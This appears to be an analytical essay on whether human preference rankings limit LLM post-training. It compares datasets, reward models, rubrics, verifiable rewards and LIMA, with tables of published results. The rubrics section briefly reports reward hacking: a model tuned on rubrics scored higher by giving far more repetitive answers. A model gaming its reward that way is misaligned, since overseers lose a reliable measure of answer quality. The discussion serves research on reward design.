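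Pluralism is harder on moral and political questions. An answer that presents several views may seem fair to one person and evasive to another. Pluralism also requires varied outputs, and the survey behind Community Alignment found that models seldom produce them by default. A model that adapts to each user's values may also end up confirming what that user already believes.

A developer can reasonably apply a common rule to dangerous requests, settle factual disputes by checking the answers, and allow variation in style. For the moral questions that remain, Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding decision by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions. A developer could similarly train on one ranking but keep every labeller's choice and reasons, so that a later team can see who disagreed and reconsider the decision.

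## Testing whether human rankings are the bottleneck

A good test would change only the rankings and keep the base model, prompts, outputs and training method the same. The researchers would then compare the gain with what they could get by changing something else. What they need to vary depends on which claim they are testing:

| Claim | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings are too scarce | The number of comparisons | More comparisons improve the policy by more than the same money spent elsewhere |
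| Rankings aren't good enough | How carefully labellers check the same outputs | Better labels help more than a better algorithm or a larger reward model |
| Rankings set the target | The guidance or the labellers | The policy's behaviour follows the change, and the developer can't easily get that behaviour another way |

Most of the available experiments vary several of these things at once, so their results need some untangling.

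### What a comparison costs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a project at Skywork AI, a Chinese company. Each comparison took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which works out at roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels.

Most developers would probably pay more than $0.70 for a five-minute comparison. That is only $8.40 an hour, and some of the labellers were the paper's own authors, who worked unpaid. The labellers for Community Alignment earned at least $28 an hour, and at that rate a five-minute comparison would cost $2.33 in wages alone. If a specialist on $90 an hour needs an hour to check two long reports, one comparison costs $90. At these rates, $50,000 would pay for about 21,000 of the five-minute comparisons but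 only about 550 of the hour-long ones.

Whether more comparisons are worth buying depends on what kind they are. Aouad and colleagues' experiments suggested that the benefit of adding more falls steeply once a developer has a few hundred thousand. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked public comparisons to their starting set barely improved the reward model. They also trained reward models in the same way on each of 39 public datasets. The best dataset gave an average score of 69.4 on seven tests, while all of them combined gave 68.9.

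With checked data, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. So a developer with millions of comparisons can still have too few useful ones. But language models had written the prompts or outputs in over 99% of this public data, so the results don't show what 12 million careful human rankings would have done.

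### Preference data against algorithms

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared preference data with other parts of the training process. The study started with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and tuned it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. It then tried PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and several reward models. The scores are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

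| Change | Average score before and after |
|---|---|
| Tuning on the best dataset, UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4) | 56.8, 61.0 |
| Tuning on the best human-labelled dataset (Anthropic's) | 56.8, 58.1 |
| Tuning on the worst dataset (2024 Chatbot Arena votes) | 56.8, 51.5 |
| Using PPO instead of DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0, 62.2 |
| Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 13-billion one | 62.2, 62.8 |
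| Training the smaller reward model on a mixture of datasets | 62.2, 61.6 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that better preference data brought the largest improvements, followed by the choice of algorithm. This is a fair reading of the table, but the datasets differ in their prompts and outputs as well as their labels. They came closest to changing only the labels with UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 had given each output an overall score and separate scores for several qualities. Using the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain is about the same as the average gain from switching to PPO across five datasets. The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of dataset matters than that the labels matter.

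It also gives little evidence that human rankings were too few. Anthropic's dataset had 158,530 comparisons and Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had 9,270, yet they produced almost the same average score, 58.1 and 58.0. The model's score for factual knowledge stayed within about a point of where it started with every dataset, so none of them taught it much new information.

### What HelpSteer3-Preference added

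Wang and colleagues present HelpSteer3-Preference as a large advance. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The best scores in the papers that introduced these tests were 70.1% and 64.3%.

Those two new scores come from different reward models. One used only the multilingual part of the data, and the other used everything except the multilingual part. The earlier models had also started from different base models. A fairer comparison keeps the base model fixed and uses each dataset whole. The researchers also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of an output before scoring it. This gives four combinations:

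| Data | Ordinary reward model: RM-Bench, JudgeBench | Generative reward model: RM-Bench, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (9,125 samples) | 77.3%, 68.6% | 81.7%, 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (40,476 samples) | 78.5%, 68.9% | 82.7%, 75.1% |

Training on more than four times as much data, over half of it labelled by specialists, added 0.3 to 3.1 points. Switching to generative reward models added 3.4 to 6.2 points, though some of that gain comes from their base model, which was different and had been trained to reason. Generative reward models also need over 100 times as much computation for each score. On these tests, at least, human preference data was not the main bottleneck.

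Higher scores on such tests don't guarantee a better policy, though. When Wang and colleagues used their reward models to tune Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the multilingual one had the best RM-Bench score but raised Llama's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to only 69.8. The new English one raised it to 87.0. An older Nvidia reward model, with a much lower RM-Bench score of 70.7%, raised it to 80.7, about three quarters of the English model's gain. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the reward models may not explain all of these differences. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues' mixture of datasets raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse.

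### How people and models curated 26 million comparisons

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million, of which people had fully verified fewer than 500,000. They divided the work between people and language models as follows:

1. Language models wrote notes on each comparison in a starting pool. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge this particular pair.
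2. People checked a small share of the comparisons, using these notes, search engines and AI assistants. They made the final decision themselves. The researchers called these the gold labels.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the gold labels.
4. Wherever it made mistakes or was unsure, they looked for similar unchecked comparisons. Language models labelled these after seeing up to eight gold examples that resembled them.
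5. After eight rounds, which produced about a million comparisons, the researchers processed the remaining tens of millions automatically. They trained a second reward model on gold labels alone and used both reward models, with language models as judges in doubtful cases, to decide which comparisons to keep.

In an experiment on the first round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while having people filter them raised it by 2.3. This looks like strong support for human judgement, but another experiment shows that it depended on the help people had:

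| What labellers could use | Average score (71.0 at the start) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two outputs | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the notes from language models | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

People without help added 0.4 points, hardly more than language models added alone. That gain is also smaller than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the researchers had already found between the three sets of comparisons they gave to labellers. Most of the benefit came from better checking, which fits the earlier evidence that labellers miss factual errors. This suggests that a developer could gain more by giving labellers better tools than by hiring more of them.

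The researchers also had each method relabel the gold comparisons, and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who relabelled them | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Guided models did better than people or models alone, but the gold labels are not an independent standard because people made them with AI help, which put unaided people at a disadvantage. The best method also took its examples from the gold set. On subjective comparisons, where there is less to look up, guided models without those examples beat unaided people by only one point.

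Better reward models led to better policies. Liu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using an older 8-billion-parameter reward model, an older 27-billion-parameter one, and a new 8-billion-parameter one trained on their curated data. The scores are averages over four tests of how well a model answers requests.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
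| Older, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Here, better data helped more than using a reward model over three times as large. This is probably the clearest sign that preference data can limit instruction tuning. But people had verified at most about 2% of that data, so the result doesn't show that human rankings were the limit. A modest number of carefully checked human labels seems to have made a very large number of machine labels useful.

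### Data that taught the wrong target

Ivison and colleagues found that tuning Tülu 2 on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024 improved its instruction following from 44.2 to 50.7 but cut its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Tuning the same starting model with the same algorithm on Anthropic's comparisons raised safety to 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may also have disliked refusals.

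Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' comparison of 39 datasets, the larger of two Chatbot Arena datasets averaged only 61.7 across all the tests but was the best at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes. It would be good data for a developer who wants to please those voters, but not for one who cares about correct answers and safety. The datasets in both studies differ in more than their labels, but the results are what we would expect if rankings determine what tuning optimizes for.

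### Labels from models that follow written principles

An AI judge can replace human labellers for many comparisons if people set the criteria. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles and had a language model apply one of them to choose the less harmful of two outputs. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI judge replaced human rankings only for harmlessness.

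UltraFeedback goes further and uses GPT-4 for all of the scoring. Wang and colleagues object that this limits the dataset to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.0% on RewardBench. That is too pessimistic if the errors are random, because tuning still worked fairly well with many more wrong labels in the label-noise experiments described earlier. The objection is serious if GPT-4 makes the same mistake every time, as it does when it favours its own style.

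In Liu and colleagues' test, a version of UltraFeedback gave an average score of 68.8 and HelpSteer3-Preference gave 68.2, so GPT-4's labels were about as useful as those of Nvidia's specialists. Ivison and colleagues also used two AlpacaFarm datasets, one with human labels, which gave an average of 56.2, and one twice the size with GPT-4's labels, which gave 56.9. Neither improved much on the starting model. AI labels can evidently match ordinary human ones on these tests, although language models produced some of the tests' reference answers.

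### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should or should not contain. A language model checks an output against each item, and the weighted total becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each item as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall.

Here is an invented rubric for the earlier question about storing cooked rice. Output A was the most complete but claimed that reheating makes old rice safe, B was short and correct, C was correct but repetitive, and D declined to answer.

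| Item | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: refrigerate within an hour | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Important: eat within a day or freeze | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optional: reheat until it steams | 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Optional: doesn't repeat itself | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pitfall: says reheating makes rice left out overnight safe | −5 | Yes | No | No | No |
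| Total | | 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The order is B, C, A, D. If the pitfall had a weight of −10, A would score 0 and fall below the refusal, as it did when the guidance put truthfulness first. If nobody had thought to include the pitfall, A would rank first with 10 points. A rubric makes these decisions visible, and it can be used to score any number of new outputs without another labeller, so it stays useful for longer than a ranking. But somebody still has to choose the weights and anticipate the mistakes.

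Policies can also exploit rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), tuning a model on rubrics raised the coverage score of its answers to science questions from 51.8 to 62.9 but made them far more repetitive. The AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the tuned model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. At most 1% of the answers it preferred passed a redundancy check, compared with 35–42% for the untuned model. Another AI judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not rate the extra completeness as worth the length. Because the two judges disagreed, a developer would need to ask some readers what they want.

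Several recent methods reintroduce human preferences at this stage. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generated images and other media, a model writes five candidate rubrics for each human comparison, and a verifier checks whether they support the person's choice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a rubric writer when its rubric favours the reply people preferred in an emotional conversation. A second reward favours rubrics that give the most weight to the kind of support the preferred reply used most.

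*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies the idea to long research reports. Rubrics written for each question predicted people's choices better than general criteria people wrote in advance. The paper treats human preference as the main training signal, since adding rewards for format and AI-judged quality improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. But even the best version picked the report people preferred only about 66% of the time, so the rubrics missed much of what those people wanted.

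### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without judges of any kind. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and rewards the policy if the output is correct or passes. People still supply the problems, correct answers and tests, but only once per problem, however many outputs the policy generates.

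These rewards are only as good as the checks, as Wen and colleagues' two easy programming tests showed. A test suite also doesn't measure whether code is readable, and stories and brainstorming have no correct answer to check. Wang and colleagues note that developers who use automatic rewards for mathematics and code also stress the need for human feedback for other tasks.

### A thousand demonstrations

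*LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), is the best-known argument for skipping rankings. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, with no rankings or reinforcement learning. Human evaluators judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

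This was an impressive result for so little data, and it is consistent with OpenAI's SFT model beating FLAN and T0 without rankings. Ivison and colleagues' scores also suggest that much of the improvement comes from the imitation stage. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama 2 base model's truthfulness score from 32.7 to 56.6 and its safety score from 32.7 to 91.8. The best preference data then added 12.7 points to truthfulness and almost nothing to safety.

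LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different base models, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of rankings. To show that rankings were unnecessary, the researchers would have had to tune LIMA further on rankings and find no improvement. GPT-4 also gave a better answer than LIMA in 57% of cases. Many of LIMA's examples were highly rated answers from internet forums, so readers had already done some of the ranking by voting. Tülu 2 had far more demonstrations than LIMA and still gained 4.2 points from preference data.

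### What developers did in 2026

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes moving away from human rankings. It checks outputs on easily verified tasks with rules or test cases. For other tasks, it has dropped reward models that output a single number, because they need extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being tuned judges its own outputs under rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models in broadly this way, then trains the final model to imitate them.

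The company says that this works better with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In its description of the method, it doesn't say how many annotations it used or compare the results with those from an ordinary reward model, so we have to take the claim largely on trust. A model that judges its own outputs may also miss the errors it tends to make.

Meta and OpenAI still paid people to judge outputs, Meta for its character models and OpenAI for Project Lily, where contractors mostly rated understanding, tone and clarity. These qualities are the hardest to check with a program, which suggests that developers use programs for what they can check automatically and people for the rest, but three companies are too few to establish what most developers do. It's also unclear from the Lily documents whether OpenAI trains on the ratings directly or uses them to test other rewards.

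### Ranking outputs or writing the rules

Human judgement is probably moving from ranking outputs to writing principles, rubrics and tests. A rule covers outputs nobody has seen yet, and a developer can read and correct it. But some intuitions are hard to turn into rules, which is why Anthropic left its early guidance so open. Learning rubrics from human comparisons is an attempt to get around this difficulty.

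Where rules replace human rankings in training, rankings could still be useful for testing the rules, which takes far fewer rankings than training does. About 1,000 independent comparisons are enough to measure, to within three percentage points, how often a rubric agrees with people. These would cost $500 at the $0.50 per label that Liu and colleagues assume in a sample budget, but $90,000 for hour-long expert comparisons at $90 each.

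That second figure is the main reason to think reliable human rankings are becoming scarcer even as developers need fewer of them. Liu and colleagues found comparisons that people without specialist knowledge couldn't judge, and concluded that language models with search tools were the only practical option unless a developer paid for experts. They also prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that labellers couldn't decide. This made sense for their project, but it leaves the fewest human labels on questions that can't be checked any other way. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study showed that using experts doesn't fully solve the problem either.

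Rubrics may ease the shortage if an expert can write one faster than they can check several long reports, but may worsen it if the expert has to read those reports anyway to find out what the rubric should penalise. A developer could test this by giving two groups of experts the same prompts and the same number of hours, with one group ranking outputs and the other writing rubrics. The developer would then tune one copy of a model on the rankings and another on the rubrics, and have a third group of experts compare the two copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which.
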